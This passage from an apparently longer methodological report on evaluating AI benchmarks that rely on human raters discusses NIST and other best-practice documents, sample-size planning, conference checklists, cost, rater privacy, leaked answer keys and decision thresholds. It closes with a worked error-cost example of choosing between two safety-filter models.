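NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a second NIST document, a draft about automated benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft suits tests of a model against an existing answer key, but its stated subject does not include human rating.

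The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes building evaluations and interpreting results from its scope, so it isn't meant to help readers judge a gap.

*How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, LREC 2026) introduces sk-power, a free Python library for planning evaluations. It simulates evaluations, estimates minimum detectable effects and checks whether reported gains are reliable. The paper's abstract doesn't mention rater variance, so a benchmark builder whose raters each judge many items should check that any simulation includes it. Otherwise the result will be too optimistic. The Variance Estimation Toolkit described earlier includes rater variance when used with the resampling schemes that track individual raters.

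The checklist in Bean and colleagues' review comes closest to covering the whole problem. They ask builders to justify their benchmark's statistical power, give uncertainty estimates for all main scores, describe their raters' demographics, and use metrics that capture variation in subjective labels instead of reducing them to a single answer. They don't explicitly ask for R or for intervals that account for the choice of raters. They suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item skipped.

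Conferences have checklists too, but there is little evidence that they have changed reporting. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced one in 2022, based on an earlier NeurIPS checklist and covering data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each rating task by the share of relevant details reported. The scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, went up slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, and a comparison over time can't isolate its effect. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers.

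### Cost

Most of these practices use data that the builder already has. In the specimen, only the noise ceiling and the split scores need extra ratings, and those add 2,000 to the original 6,000. A builder who wanted only the ceiling could collect four extra ratings on each of 200 conversations instead of 500. That would add 800 ratings and widen the ceiling's margin from about 2.6 to 3.4 points.

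Recruiting and training 60 people instead of five costs more, and for some specialist subjects it may be impossible. The builder can then report the wide interval that five raters produce, or limit the claim to those five people's opinions.

Mei and colleagues accept that documentation takes time and that teams testing new models every week may reasonably put speed first. They still recommend a minimum level of documentation when people do the rating, and show that a paragraph of about 160 words can hold most of the essential details. An internal test for choosing between two drafts needs less documentation than a public leaderboard that other companies use to choose a safety filter.

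### Privacy and leaked answers

Releasing individual ratings can compromise raters' privacy. A long series of judgments about religion, sex or politics may reveal a rater's views, and demographic details may identify the rater. Five age bands, two genders, four regions and four levels of education make 160 combinations. If the 60 raters in the specimen were spread across these at random, about 70% would be the only person in their combination.

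Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers on subjective tasks to describe raters' backgrounds, but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data that is unnecessary or unsafe. Rater identifiers are usually more useful than demographics for judging a gap, because they let readers measure how much the result varies between people, whereas the traits recorded in *PluriHarms* explained little of the variance in ratings. Benchmark builders can therefore release random identifiers that are not linked to recruitment-site accounts, and publish demographics only as totals for the whole pool. Raters should know about the release before they agree to take part.

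Some ratings will be too sensitive to publish. The builder can still report how much each model's score and the gap between models vary from rater to rater, or run the resampling privately and publish the resulting intervals. Readers would have to trust the calculation, but they would learn much more than from the score alone.

Published ratings also reveal the answer key, and developers may train on it, deliberately or not. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some items private. A benchmark could release every rating for one random half of its items and score new models on the other half.

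### Thresholds and decisions

Requiring significance tests could replace one bad habit with another. Readers could treat a p-value of 0.049 as a discovery and one of 0.051 as a tie, and they could mistake a shared rank for proof that two models are equally good.

Reporting the interval and choosing in advance what size of gap would matter reduces this risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends separating statistical importance from engineering importance at the design stage. Suppose a company decides that only a lead of 2 points in true accuracy would justify changing its safety filter. The specimen's interval, from −0.5 to 4.5, includes zero and leads well above 2, so the benchmark has shown neither that A is better nor that its lead is too small to matter.

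A company choosing a filter has to consider more than statistical significance. If A and B cost the same and the company has neither installed, A is the sensible choice on accuracy alone. If all gaps were equally plausible beforehand, A would have about a 94% chance of being the more accurate model, given the specimen's data. If the company already uses B and replacing it would be expensive, it might reasonably want stronger evidence.

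Accuracy alone may also be the wrong basis for the decision, because missing an unsafe conversation usually does more harm than a false alarm. The table gives illustrative errors for 1,000 conversations, 100 of which are unsafe by the population's verdict.

| | Unsafe conversations missed | False alarms | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 140 | 82% |
| Model B | 20 | 180 | 80% |

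B is less accurate, but it is the better choice if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. For tests of AI tools that screen research papers, *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends reporting complete tables of each kind of right and wrong verdict, so that readers can do this calculation using their own judgment of how bad each error is.

Such tables also need correcting for label noise. Scored against single ratings with q = 0.8, A would appear to have 184 misses and 124 false alarms, and B would appear to have 160 of each. B would therefore seem the better choice if a miss was more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A company for which a miss was between 1.5 and 2 times as bad would wrongly choose B, however many conversations the benchmark contained.
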